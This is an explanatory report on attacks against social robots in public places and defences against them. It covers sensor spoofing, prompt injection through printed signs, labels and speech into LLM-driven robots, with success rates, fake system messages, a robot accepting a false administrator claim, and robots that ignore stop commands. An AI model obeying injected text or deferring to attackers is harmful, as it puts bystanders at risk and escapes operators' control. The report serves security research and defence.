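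Some attacks alter the camera instead of the scene. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found that a carefully placed scratch turns bright lights into streaks, which mislead software that judges distance from a single image. In recorded driving scenes, vehicles appeared up to 32% closer or 36% farther away than they were. The attacker needs time to scratch the lens undisturbed, but a robot left unsupervised in a lobby often has its cameras within arm's reach. Blinding a camera with a sticker or a bright lamp is much easier. Software can check for dark, frozen or streaked images and slow the robot until someone cleans the lens.

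A false face could deceive a robot that recognises staff or releases a delivery to a particular guest. Holding up a photograph no longer works well. *UiAs* (2026) tested 12 phone and tablet models, with 30 attempts on each. Flat images failed, but realistic 3D masks of the owner unlocked the devices 64% of the time on average. Making such a mask requires detailed knowledge of one person's face, so the attack targets a chosen victim. *Ghost Attack* (2026) used a 19th-century stage illusion, in which a reflection appears to float in the air, to fool five open-source face recognition models and software meant to detect fakes. Its success rate varied between models. Neither study tested a robot. A one-time code sent to the guest's phone would be a sensible second check before a robot opens its compartment.

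### Laser rangefinders and depth cameras

A laser rangefinder, or lidar, sends out pulses of light and times their reflections. If the round trip takes Δt, the object is cΔt/2 away, where c is the speed of light. Software collects many of these measurements, marks the occupied places on a map and plans a path around them. The distances are correct only if the returning light is the robot's own and has travelled in a straight line.

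A mirror violates the second assumption. Suppose a mirror stands 2 metres from the robot and reflects a pillar 3 metres from the mirror. The lidar adds the two distances and records a pillar 5 metres straight ahead, behind the mirror, where there may be nothing. A mirror can also deflect light away from a real object, which then disappears from the data. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, produced both effects outdoors with about $60 worth of mirrors, and the false obstacles triggered emergency braking in an experimental self-driving vehicle. They did not test a social robot, but hotel lobbies often have mirrors, and roboticists have long struggled with the same errors when they occur by accident.

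Software can remove many of these phantoms. *MirrorGuard* (2026) removed 96% of the false points in nine real recordings of a mirror attack, starting within one scan of the phantom's appearance. It deleted only 0.14% of the genuine points in the area behind the mirrors, which matters because a filter that deletes real obstacles is worse than no filter.

Attackers can also break the first assumption by firing laser pulses at the sensor. This requires more specialised equipment, accurate timing and constant aim. *You Can't See Me* (2022) used the method to hide a pedestrian from a lidar mounted on a household robot vacuum, which moved at 0.1 metres per second and started 5 metres away. The aim was imprecise, and parts of the pedestrian remained visible in several frames.

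False pulses can also make a robot lose its place. Many robots work out their position by matching each new laser scan to earlier ones, and a false wall that moves back and forth throws off the match. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) tested this indoors on a lidar and motion sensor mounted together like those of a mobile robot. Three widely used positioning programs were off by at least 3 metres in nearly 100% of runs. This result is weaker than it sounds because the team ran the software 100 times on each recording instead of carrying out 100 separate attacks. They also assumed that the attacker knew the route and the lidar model.

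Nagata and colleagues recommend lidars that vary the timing of their pulses, since an attacker cannot easily imitate an unpredictable signal. For older lidars, they propose comparing the laser-based position with data from the robot's motion sensors and wheel rotation. In simulation, this check caught 97% of the attacks, and 96% of its alarms were correct. Motion sensors can also be spoofed. *Securing the Future* (Afroze, Tu and Hei, 2024) cites experiments that manipulated two self-balancing robots this way. To evade the check, however, an attacker would have to deceive both kinds of sensor at once and keep their false readings consistent.

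A stereo depth camera measures distance by comparing two images taken from slightly different positions, since nearby objects shift more between them than distant ones. DoubleStar, an earlier attack described by He and colleagues, pointed two bright lights at a stereo camera to create a false shift.

An attacker can jam a lidar simply by flooding it with strong light. However, *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2026) notes that the number of points the lidar records usually changes abruptly, which software can detect, and that the effect ends when the light does. When the robot detects jamming, it should stop or creep forward, and not treat missing data as empty floor.

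### Location markers and beacons

Some robots also locate themselves using printed square markers in the building. The robot's camera reads a number from each marker, and its software looks that number up on a map. Nothing in the marker shows whether it is in the right place, so an attacker could copy or move one to mislead the robot about its position. Li (2025), in *Adjustable AprilTags For Identity Secured Tasks*, argues that fixed markers suit closed sites such as warehouses, but that public places need markers whose patterns can change. A cheaper precaution is to mount fixed markers out of reach and have the robot reject any marker that implies a sudden jump in its position.

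Positioning that relies on radio beacons has a similar weakness. A device estimates its position from the identity and strength of nearby Wi-Fi or Bluetooth signals, and an attacker can record these signals in one place and replay them in another. *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* (2025) reports an attack that did this with an ordinary Wi-Fi router while jamming satellite signals. Phones showed the wrong location without warning their users. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) adds that a false Wi-Fi access point can also intercept data from devices that connect to it.

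Ultra-wideband beacons are more precise because they measure how long a radio signal takes to arrive. *UWBAD* (2024) jammed a commercial indoor system of this kind with off-the-shelf chips. The attack works once the tracked tag is far enough from the beacon, so a robot carrying a tag is more exposed at the far end of a lobby than beside the beacon.

In *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017), researchers gave a small Khepera robot false indoor position signals and blocked its lidar in a 3-by-4-metre enclosure. They detected the attacks by checking whether the robot's reported movement was physically consistent with its wheel commands. A social robot could use the same check, although people pushing or bumping into it would cause some false alarms.

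### A phantom in the lobby

Suppose a guide robot is leading a guest to the lifts when its lidar registers an object one metre ahead that isn't there. The software marks the spot as occupied, and the robot slows down, steers around it or stops. If the false object fills the gap between a sofa and the reception desk, the robot may ask someone to step aside when no one is there. The guest might walk into the robot's back, but the likely result is delay and some embarrassment. It would be more serious if the robot stopped in a fire exit.

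A depth camera on the same robot shows a clear floor, so the designer has to decide what the robot does when its sensors disagree. If either sensor can stop the robot, the phantom still stops it. If both must agree, the phantom fails, but an attacker can cause a collision by hiding a real suitcase from one sensor. Around children and older guests, an unnecessary stop is better than a collision. The robot could also slow down, look again from a different angle and call staff if the disagreement continues.

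A second sensor is little help if the software largely ignores it. With technical help from the vendor, Hallyburton and Pajic installed malicious software in the lidar of a military-style ground vehicle, then activated it with a light signal from about 30 metres away. False obstacles made the vehicle abandon its mission, and hiding a real one made it crash, although its cameras were working normally. The light signal would not have this effect on a robot unless the malicious software was already installed.

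A bumper helps when the lidar misses a real object, because it cuts the motors on contact. It would not help against the phantom object, because the robot stops before it could touch anything. *From Virtual Reality to the Emerging Discipline of Perception Engineering* (2024) notes that anyone can set off a contact sensor by pressing it. A bumper therefore gives pranksters another way to stop the robot.

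A speed limit doesn't prevent either error, but it makes a collision less harmful. A robot's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so a 60-kilogram robot carries 30 joules at 1 metre per second and 7.5 joules at half that speed. A slower robot also needs less distance to stop. A separate controller that ignores the false sensor data has to enforce the limit. Legged robots can still fall on stairs at low speed. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, warns that errors of centimetres can cause a missed step.

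### Noise, distance and movement

Laboratory attacks on sensors may not work in a busy lobby. *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (2025), a survey, found that changing viewpoints and complex surroundings limited early attacks on navigating robots. The patch in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres and from straight ahead. Some attacks also go out of date. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) found that "master faces", which researchers designed to impersonate many people at once, fooled only outdated systems.

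Recent experiments have weakened this objection, particularly for attacks that use sound. Ning and colleagues found that noise of 70 to 75 decibels, similar to a noisy office or city traffic, shortened the range of their attack by only about a metre. The attack had a range of 7.6 metres on one phone while a person walked back and forth through the beam. When someone carried the target phone while walking at 1 metre per second, the attack still succeeded at least half the time at 6.2 metres. Mirrors, printed clothing and scratched lenses need no aiming once they are in place. A slow or stationary social robot is also an easier target than a car.

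None of the experiments described here attacked a social robot in a public place, and the robot's own fans, motors and casing could change the results. Surve and colleagues knew of no major public cyber-attack on a humanoid when they wrote their review. A stronger reason to expect few attacks on sensors is that simpler methods exist. For example, a person who wants to stop a robot can put a suitcase in front of it. Spoofing its lidar makes sense only for someone who wants to stay hidden, hide a real obstacle or divert the robot without anyone noticing.

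### What a tapped robot gives away

Tapping a sensor from outside the robot is hard. Electronic parts leak faint radio signals, and an attacker can strengthen the leak by beaming radio waves at them. *Injected and Leaked* (2026) recovered sound from audio output devices at up to 30 metres with amplified equipment, but from microphones only at about 30 centimetres. Headphones run on 1 to 2 volts, while microphones produce a few thousandths of a volt. The range grows with the square root of the voltage, so cutting the voltage by a factor of a thousand cuts the range by a factor of about thirty. *EveGuard* (2024) puts the range of purely passive radio eavesdropping at around 50 centimetres and considers live speech an unlikely target for eavesdropping through physical side effects. A robot's loudspeaker may therefore be easier to tap than its microphone, but the attacker would then hear only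 the robot's half of the conversation.

An attacker who wants the rest of the robot's recordings will probably break into its software or cloud service and copy them there. The sensors keep working as intended while this happens.

A fixed security camera watches one area, usually from the ceiling, and people can learn where it points. A robot approaches people, faces them up close and invites them to talk. It may follow a guest from the reception desk to a bedroom door. It also stands near people who are talking to each other and have forgotten about it. Oruma and colleagues warn in their later survey that social robots could gather vast amounts of personal information while users have little control over the collection.

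| Compromised source | What it discloses | How to limit the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Faces, companions, name badges, documents, screens and fingers entering a code | Discard images once the robot has used them to steer; keep the robot away from payment desks |
| Microphone array | Conversations, recognisable voices and the direction of each speaker | Fit a switch that physically disconnects the microphones; delete audio that contains no request |
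| Map | Room layout, doors, narrow passages and areas closed to the robot | Encrypt the map; store no more detail than navigation requires |

Afroze and colleagues give the example of an intruder who uses a robot's camera to capture passwords and card details as people type them. Unlike a single microphone, a microphone array lets software compare when a sound reaches each microphone to estimate where a voice came from, and so which of two people at a table made a remark.

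The robot's map can be sensitive even if it contains no pictures of people. A burglar could use it to find a back corridor, and a log of the robot's trips shows when that corridor is usually empty. An intruder who combines the log with delivery records and data from the camera and microphones can learn who was where, with whom and what they said. Because buildings change slowly, the map also stays useful for longer than most recordings, so a hotel should erase it before returning a rented robot or selling an old one.

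## How can an attacker control what the robot understands and says?

An attacker can speak an instruction to the robot, show a written one to its camera, or replace the system prompt. Spoken and written instructions are forms of prompt injection, and they succeed only if the language model follows them. Replacing the system prompt is more reliable because the model then receives the attacker's text as its legitimate instructions. An attacker who only wants the robot to say something can bypass the model and send words to the speech software.

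### Why the model cannot tell who is speaking

Speech recognition software turns sound into text and usually discards the speaker's voice and direction. If a receptionist and a stranger say the same thing, the model receives the same text. To treat them differently, the robot needs a separate way to identify the speaker, such as a staff login.

*From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch, 2025), a conference talk on attacking AI applications, shows that the model receives the system prompt and the user's words as one input, with markers around each part. The model then produces a likely continuation of the whole input. Training usually teaches it to prioritize the system prompt, but this is only a learned tendency. An operating system, by contrast, checks permissions every time a guest account tries to delete a file.

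A social robot's job includes following many instructions from strangers, so it cannot ignore them all. A guide robot should help a guest who asks the way to the lifts, but refuse if the same guest asks it to follow another guest upstairs. Both requests reach the model as ordinary sentences from a member of the public.

The model's reply can include a command to move, so a misreading that would give a chatbot's user a wrong answer can send a robot to the wrong place. Lynch names two conditions for an attack: the attacker's text must reach the model, and it must then be able to cause some effect. A robot that talks to the public meets the first condition by design, so its designers have more control over what effects the text can cause.

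*AuthGuard-R* (2026), which proposes a defence for robots run by language models, lists web pages, the robot's memory and messages from other AI agents as routes of attack, in addition to speech and signs. For example, a robot that looks up a restaurant's menu online could pick up an instruction that an attacker has added to the page.

### Written instructions

Many newer robots use a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text and can read any writing in view. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a printed sign could take control of such a model. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) calls this the first academic study of the threat in machines with bodies.

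Simply holding up a sign often failed, so the team had one language model propose short phrases and learn from the target model's refusals, while a search program adjusted the colours. They looked for a sign π that worked on as many images Iᵢ as possible, meaning that f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ. Here g adds the sign to the image, p is the system's own prompt, f is the target model and yᵢ is the answer the attacker wants.

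The signs were tested on three simulated or recorded tasks, using GPT-4o and a smaller open model, InternVL. With GPT-4o, they diverted a drone's emergency landing in 73% of cases, changed a self-driving system's decision in 82%, and made a police drone pick the wrong car in 92%. The figures were almost the same on images that the search program had not used. InternVL was less consistent, with success rates of 51% to 67% on new images. The wording mattered more than the colours. In the landing task, a well-chosen phrase in plain colours worked 26% of the time, while a poorly chosen phrase in optimised colours worked 6% of the time.

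Burbano and colleagues then printed signs for a small robotic car whose path was blocked by a second car. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly ordered the car forward in 4% of cases. This rose to 88% with a sign on the obstacle and 93% with a sign beside it. For InternVL, the rate rose from 17% to 54% with a sign on the obstacle and 42% with one beside it. These are percentages of the models' answers to photographs taken in different positions and lighting, not of collisions. The car was not a social robot, and the test was a research demonstration with no members of the public present.

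One of GPT-4o's explanations mentioned that the car might hit something, but cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed. This attack differs from the printed patches and clothing that fool a camera's software, because the model recognised the obstacle and still gave the wrong order. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked on the driving system, so staff might overlook a malicious sign because they cannot read it.

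The attacker needs some preparation. Burbano and colleagues assumed that the attacker could query the same model beforehand and knew the robot's task and system prompt. These assumptions are plausible for a robot that uses a standard commercial model with a published prompt, but less so for a hotel's customised guide robot.

*RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) compared more models on a simpler task. In a simulation of the TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot, software read a label on an object and passed the text to a language model, which chose between two zones. Dorzhiev added three kinds of malicious text. One was an open instruction to drop the task, another imitated a system message, and the last imitated the markers that separate parts of a model's input. Dorzhiev ran each attack 100 times on each model.

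| Model | Parameters | Open override | Fake system message | Fake markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | about 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 99% | 93% | 61% |

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and how many it has is a rough measure of its size. Size did not protect these models, since the 70-billion-parameter model failed every time while two much smaller ones resisted the open override. But the comparison covers only a few models, which were also trained differently. Dorzhiev suspects that the two resistant models had learned to reject certain phrases, because they failed completely when the attack took another form. DeepSeek's 61% would be higher if Dorzhiev had excluded the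 15 runs with late answers instead of counting them as failures.

The experiment is a weak test of whether a model can tell its operator from a stranger, because the robot was designed to take its orders from labels. Someone who could replace a label could simply write the other destination on it. A robot that takes its destination from a staff account and reads labels only to identify parcels would be harder to attack.

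Dorzhiev also tested a filter that checked each message against a set of rules and sent suspicious ones to a second language model for a decision. The filter stopped all the known attacks, but 58 of 570 disguised attempts got through. All 58 used two of the 19 disguises, and the rules passed them as harmless, so the second model never saw them. The filter blocked none of 20 ordinary commands, but each named only one zone. One rule blocked any message that named both zones, so it would also block a guest who asks for the restaurant and then decides on the bar in the same message.

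False sensor readings can enter a prompt too. In another of Dorzhiev's tests, software turned lidar data into a written description of the surroundings and placed it in the system prompt. An attacker with access to the robot's internal ROS 2 messages sent false readings, and DeepSeek, which had no other information about the room, made the robot turn or stop in all 90 runs. Dorzhiev points out that an attacker with this access could command the wheels directly. The advantage of false readings is that the log shows a robot sensibly avoiding an obstacle. Requiring authentication for ROS 2 messages would block both methods.

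### Spoken instructions

Dorzhiev also turned the three malicious texts into synthetic speech and transcribed them with the speech recognition program Whisper. DeepSeek followed the attacker's instruction in 89 of 90 runs, and the other run timed out. Whisper's transcript of one text had a word error rate of 92%, but DeepSeek still picked out the destination. Poor speech recognition is therefore not much protection. The test did not cover noise or distance, because Dorzhiev made one recording of each attack and reused its transcript. Using ultrasound or a laser would hide the words from people nearby, but would not make the model more likely to follow them.

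In December 2025, Qu, Xu and Xiao presented attacks on Unitree's humanoid robots in *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress in Hamburg. A single spoken or typed sentence bypassed the safety rules of the robot's AI agent and led to remote code execution with root access. According to heise online's *39C3*, the robot, a Unitree G1, uses a ChatGPT model to turn voice commands into actions. The researchers got the model to issue operating-system commands, which the robot then ran.

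Researchers showed that an attacker can gain root access to the G1, a general-purpose humanoid that can serve as a social robot, by getting a sentence to its AI agent by voice or text. Root access made it possible to reach the robot's camera and speaker. Better training might have stopped that particular sentence, but a more reliable fix is to give the model a short list of permitted actions and run its software from an account with few privileges. The demonstration did not target a robot at work in a public place.

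At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, a team called BT6 showed how to attack a Unitree Go2 robot dog using only its standard camera and microphone. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, reports that the dog ran on two versions of Gemini Robotics-ER, a Google model for robots. Speech near the robot became part of the model's context (the text and images it takes into account), after which the robot could behave more aggressively. A QR code carrying an instruction to rush at a person also changed its behaviour noticeably. The Go2 is not mainly a social robot, and this too was a demonstration by researchers.

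BT6 describes three kinds of failure. The robot may move in a way that violates its task or safety rules, it may accept the attacker as its operator, or it may ignore, delay or reinterpret later commands. The last kind is particularly awkward in a public place, because the robot may not respond when staff tell it to stop. A stop button should therefore cut power to the motors without involving the model. BT6 also found a built-in skill for attacking people and a command that switches off obstacle avoidance. A robot that serves the public does not need the skill, and its model should not have access to the command.

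*Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the Go2's language model did not apply its safety rules consistently across languages. Hotels and airports also have to consider which languages a robot's safety rules were tested in. A manufacturer that tests refusals only in English and Chinese could miss a failure in Spanish.

### Replacing the system prompt

Akingbola and colleagues tested both prompt injection and system prompt replacement on their Reachy Mini Lite, a social robot, but not in a public place.

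The team first used 11 manually written prompts to try to make the language model accept a false identity, reveal its system prompt, use a tool without permission, break its safety rules or store false information. They typed the prompts into a modified version of the conversation program that kept the same model and instructions. All 11 attempts failed, although in one case the model accepted a false claim of administrator authority and saved it to its memory. It did nothing unauthorised in that session.

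Akingbola and colleagues then switched from conversation to the robot's settings page, which required no login. They replaced the system prompt once from the PC that runs the robot's software and once from another device on the same network. The change took under two seconds, and the robot began answering in French in one test and Spanish in the other. The new instructions could also survive a restart.

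The tests show that the settings page was easy to exploit, but they don't establish that the model was secure. Akingbola and colleagues caution that 11 handwritten prompts are no substitute for an automated campaign, and that the two sets of attempts are not directly comparable. If each prompt had an independent one-in-five chance of succeeding, all 11 would still fail about 9% of the time (0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.09). Repeating the settings page test many times would add little, because the page had no check to overcome.

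A launch option exposed the unprotected settings page to the whole network. Another service in the same program accepted connections only from the PC itself, so the developers could have restricted this page the same way. The researchers scored the flaw 6.5 out of 10 (medium severity) under CVSS. The score reflects complete control over the robot's instructions but no demonstrated data theft or loss of service. The researchers suggest that an attacker could also misuse the camera and microphone, but they did not test this.

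An attacker could exploit a related flaw from farther away. If someone on the robot's network opened a malicious web page, their browser could save a new personality to the robot without them doing anything else. Normal browser protections prevented the page from activating the personality, so the attacker would need another way to switch it on or would have to hope that a legitimate user did so.

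The robot's memory had a similar weakness. A description given to the language model included an instruction not to save sensitive information, but the storage software did not enforce this rule. When the team called the storage function directly, it accepted a Wi-Fi password, a home address, a medical diagnosis and part of a card number. Instructions to a model cannot replace access controls, because another program can bypass the model.

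To see whether other developers make the same mistake, the researchers examined 59 public code repositories. Twelve contained genuine applications for robots or similar machines, but one disappeared before its source code could be checked. Ten of the remaining 11 let anyone who could reach them change something without authentication. One was a receptionist robot that anyone could shut down. These were hobby and student projects, so the survey shows that the mistake is easy to make with popular development tools, but not how many commercial robots have it.

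Akingbola and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one robot, one software version and one operating system. They make no claim about the full Reachy Mini, which has an onboard computer. They reported the flaw to the robot's maker, Pollen Robotics, before submitting the study.

The main recommended fixes are ordinary web security measures: requiring a login for every change, accepting connections only from the same computer by default, and rejecting requests from unrelated websites. Other recommendations are to tell the operator immediately when a personality changes and to check the stored files for tampering. A login would add little work for staff. A hotel that rarely changes its robot's personality could also switch the settings page off between changes.

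### Speaking through the robot without its language model

A talking robot needs a function that turns text into speech or plays recorded audio. Staff may use it for announcements, or to take over when the robot cannot answer. If this function accepts requests from any device that can reach it, an attacker can make the robot speak a typed sentence or play a recording. The words don't pass through the language model, so the model cannot block them.

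The attacker needs network access to the speech function, a staff account, or control of the robot. Qu and colleagues gained control of a humanoid's speaker as part of a wider takeover. If ROS 2 messages are unprotected, as in the system Dorzhiev simulated, an attacker on the network might not need root access to send messages to the speech channel.

Using the robot's speech function gives an attacker exact control over the wording, which prompt injection doesn't. But it only transmits speech to the guest, so an attacker who wants to hold a conversation must also hear the replies and respond quickly. An attacker who replaces the system prompt can leave and let the model talk to every guest that day, although it may phrase things badly or refuse. An attacker might therefore use the speech function to make a false fire announcement, but replace the prompt to get guests to reveal their room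 numbers.

The speech function should accept requests only from the robot's conversation program and authorised staff accounts. It should also keep its own log, because a log of the model's conversations would not include sentences that the model did not produce. Without a separate log, staff might waste hours investigating the wrong part of the system.

An attacker on the connection between the robot and its cloud model can also alter the data the robot sends out or the commands that come back, as described in the survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026). Improving the model would not help if the attacker changed its answer on the way back. A properly encrypted connection prevents this attack if the robot also checks that it has reached the genuine server. Huang and colleagues found that the Go2's system was missing a check of this kind.

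### Better models or checks outside the model

One reason to rely on better models is that models already resist some attacks. The Reachy Mini's model refused all 11 handwritten prompts, and two models in Dorzhiev's experiment ignored every open override. Burbano and colleagues suggest training models to be more cautious with text in images. Much of the evidence that models are vulnerable comes from old or small ones. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Dorzhiev tested models without the extra safeguards that a commercial service may add. A newer model might do considerably better on the same tests.

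A better model would still fail occasionally, and attackers can make many attempts on a robot in a lobby. If the model resists 99% of malicious instructions and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 different instructions has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Real attempts are not independent, and staff may notice someone making repeated attempts. But an attacker can practise on another copy of the same model and use only the instruction that worked on the robot. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* reports that jailbreak researchers have made a range of robots do hazardous things using only text prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

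Better language understanding does not let a robot determine who has authority. When someone in a dark suit claims to be the night manager, a highly capable model may detect that the story is odd, but it cannot verify the claim from the words alone. The problem is worse if an attacker replaces the system prompt, because a model that is better at following its operator's instructions will also be better at following the attacker's.

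Making a robot more cautious can give attackers another way to disrupt it. *AuthGuard-R* describes attacks that use false but plausible warnings to keep a robot stopped or distracted. A robot is easy to immobilise if its model obeys every warning, but a model that learns to ignore warnings may miss a real danger. An independent sensor can help check a warning about an obstacle, but not one about a gas leak.

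The alternative is to assume the model will sometimes fail and to limit the consequences. Dorzhiev concludes that defences must be part of the system around the model, and Akingbola and colleagues consider authentication a prerequisite for the model's own safety measures. *AuthGuard-R* goes further and assumes that an attacker may fully control both the planning model and the untrusted information it receives, so a separate program must decide whether to allow the planned action.

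Burbano and colleagues object to relying on authentication because it assumes a known group of trusted people, which a household may have but a street does not. A robot that accepted instructions only from registered users would be useless to a lost visitor, and a driverless car that ignored all signs would miss a road worker's warning. They argue that the machine must assess whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation and task, which requires some understanding of language and context.

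This objection is weaker if the robot sets permissions for each action rather than accepting or rejecting a person altogether. Anyone may ask for directions, but only a staff account may open a delivery compartment, send the robot into a staff corridor or change its system prompt. A conventional program can enforce these limits without interpreting the conversation. The speed limiter and emergency stop should also work independently of the conversation.

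These checks do much less to control what the robot says. A guide robot must be free to speak, and a filter for offensive words will not detect that it has sent a guest to the wrong floor. The maker can have the robot get directions and opening times from a database that the model cannot change, but much of the conversation will still depend on the model. Better training is most useful here, where a fixed rule would either miss the problem or stop the robot from speaking.

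Outside checks are therefore more justified for movement, stored data and settings, where a single failure can do the most damage. With those checks in place, a stranger who finds the right wording might still get the lobby robot to say something embarrassing or lead a guest to the wrong lift, but could not make it unlock a compartment or run software as root.

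## How can someone nearby take over the whole robot?

Someone nearby can take over a whole robot if its software trusts anyone who joins its Wi-Fi, comes within Bluetooth range or touches it. A takeover usually gives the attacker root access.

### Pepper and NAO on a shared network

SoftBank Robotics made the social robots Pepper, which greets customers in shops, and NAO, a smaller model common in schools and laboratories. The security consultancy IOActive examined many robots, none in much depth, and warned in *Hacking Robots Before Skynet* (2017) of critical flaws in robots from several makers, including SoftBank. *Adding Salt to Pepper* (Giaretta, De Donno and Dragoni, 2018) concentrated on Pepper, using two that universities had for research.

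Pepper's administration page sent the owner's username and password without encryption, so the team could read both from elsewhere on the same network. The same login opened a command line on the robot's computer. An attacker could then get root access with the default root password, which was printed in the manual and which owners had no simple way to change. Pepper also didn't limit login attempts, and the team tried 1,000 passwords in a minute. They had put the correct password at the end of their list, so the test shows how fast an attacker can try passwords but not how easy it is to guess a real owner's password.

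An attacker could control Pepper's body without a password. The robot runs a service that lets developers command it from another computer, and this service accepted any correctly written message, whoever sent it. Through it, an attacker could use every camera, microphone and moving part, shut the robot down, or erase its settings. Giaretta and colleagues hesitated to call this a bug, since nobody had designed an authentication step. They suspected that SoftBank had turned a research platform into a commercial product. Accepting commands from anyone on the network is convenient in a laboratory but riskier in a public place such as Munich Airport, where Lufthansa was trying out a Pepper in a terminal by February 2018.

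Pepper's internet connection was better protected. When the researchers impersonated the server it was contacting, the robot rejected their false certificate and kept trying until it reached the real server. SoftBank had evidently considered attackers on the internet but not attackers in the same building.

Giaretta and colleagues propose mostly routine fixes: encrypting the administration page, making owners change every password when they first switch the robot on, and limiting login attempts. Adding authentication to the command service would be slow and expensive because SoftBank would have to redesign it. They also caution that their two robots might not represent every Pepper on the market.

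### A robot held to ransom

In March 2018, Cesar Cerrudo and Lucas Apa of IOActive demonstrated ransomware on a NAO. A robot stores little data that its owner would pay to recover, so their program instead altered the files that define what the robot does. The NAO then stopped working normally and demanded bitcoin. The program could also disable the factory reset, which an owner would otherwise use to remove it.

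The attacker got in through an undocumented function that ran commands sent from another computer. According to GantNews' *Ransomware experiment shows the dangers of hacking robots* (2018), the attacker had to be on the same Wi-Fi network as the robot. The attack would probably have worked on Pepper too, because it runs the same operating system. According to IOActive, 20,000 Peppers were in use in 2,000 businesses.

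Slow repairs would have given an extortionist some leverage. IOActive's own robot broke down during the research, and the company had to ship it to the United States. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demonstrate Ransomware Attack on Robots* reports that the repair took three weeks. A better design would let the owner restore the robot from a copy of its software that no program on the robot can change.

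Accounts differ on what SoftBank fixed. IOActive reported its first findings to the company in January 2017. That August, Engadget (2017) reported SoftBank's statement that it had patched the flaws, but Apa saw little sign that any of the makers had done so. In March 2018, IOActive still knew of no fix for the function that its ransomware exploited, and Giaretta and colleagues found Pepper's command service open that same year. SoftBank may have fixed other flaws by then. An owner who still has a Pepper in a lobby should assume that it accepts commands from any device on its network, and should put it on a separate one.

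The Oman Observer's *Robot makers slow to address danger risk* reported in 2017 that the researchers had seen no sign of criminals using these flaws. A later robot, the Reachy Mini Lite, had an unprotected settings page that relied on the same trust in the local network.

### Touching the robot

In 2019, the security researcher Lance Vick disclosed a flaw in Tapia, a small social robot with a camera and microphone that stood by the bed in rooms at the Henn na Hotel, a Japanese chain. Tapia accepted new software through a short-range radio reader on its body without checking who had written it. A guest could have installed a program to watch and listen to later guests over the internet, though no case of this became known. The hotel's operator apologised and said it had taken countermeasures.

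A rented hotel room is private, but many strangers stay there in turn, each alone with the robot for hours. That makes tampering easier than in a lobby, where a receptionist might notice someone fiddling with the robot's head. Tapia's flaw was that anyone close enough to touch it could change its software. The usual remedy is signed software, which carries a mathematical proof of who made it, so the robot can reject anything its maker did not approve. A hotel could also restore each robot from a clean copy of its software between guests and fit a camera shutter.

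Someone can also get onto the network by plugging a cable into the robot's network socket, which does not require the Wi-Fi password. A robot in a public place should therefore have its sockets locked away or switched off.

Few recorded flaws require an attacker to touch the hardware. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes the Robotic Hacking Community's database of publicly known flaws in robots, drones and their AI software, launched on 2 December 2026. Of 1,134 recorded flaws that the group assessed, attackers could exploit 897 over a network or from nearby, and only eight required physical contact. Physical flaws may be under-recorded, since many engineers assume that someone with a screwdriver and enough time will get in, and don't report it as a flaw.

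### Robots that answered the whole internet

A robot that trusts its local network is safe only if that network is closed to strangers. To find out how often such networks are open, DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues (2018), in *Scanning the Internet for ROS*, searched for computers running the first version of the Robot Operating System (ROS 1). ROS 1 has a central program, the master, that tells the robot's other programs where to find each other and trusts every program that contacts it. The designers of ROS 1 deliberately left out security because they had no clear picture of the threats.

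The Brown University team contacted all of the roughly 3.7 billion public addresses in the older, more common internet addressing system. They looked for machines that responded on the port where a ROS master normally listens, then ruled out those that respond to everything and those running another web service. They asked the remaining machines only for lists of their data channels and settings, and did not read sensor data or send movement commands. They spread each scan over seven weekdays to avoid overloading anyone's network.

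Three scans between December 2017 and January 2018 found 144, 122 and 102 ROS masters, in 28 countries. More than 70% were at universities or research institutions. Most were not complete robots. Judging by the names of the data channels, an estimated 37 in the first scan were running simulations, 37 were running nothing besides the master, and 19 appeared to have both sensors and moving parts. The scans would also have missed robots that were switched off, and only 41 machines appeared in all three.

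Two of the exposed robots belonged to the researchers themselves. They had opened access to one, a two-armed Baxter, for an earlier project and forgotten to close it for several months.

To test whether they could control an exposed robot, DeMarinis and colleagues took over Herb2, a research robot at the University of Washington, with its operators' permission. From Brown they watched its camera feed at 1.5 images per second, played sounds through it and turned its neck. They needed a file from its laboratory to move the neck that day, so a stranger would have had more trouble. Herb2 was not a social robot in a public place, and probably few of the robots in the scan were. The team also set up a decoy computer to see whether anyone else was looking for ROS masters, and it recorded only their own scan. That was some reassurance in 2018, but one decoy could easily have missed a more selective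 search.

DeMarinis and colleagues advised owners to put a firewall between the robot and the internet, and to use a virtual private network (an encrypted connection for approved users) for remote access. They also hoped that ROS 2, then new, would have security built in. ROS 2 removed the master and adopted a standard called the Data Distribution Service (DDS) for exchanging messages. When its security features are on, each program has to prove its identity, messages are encrypted, and rules limit which channels a program can use. But developers have to switch these features on, and if they don't, a ROS 2 robot also accepts messages from any device that can reach it on the network.

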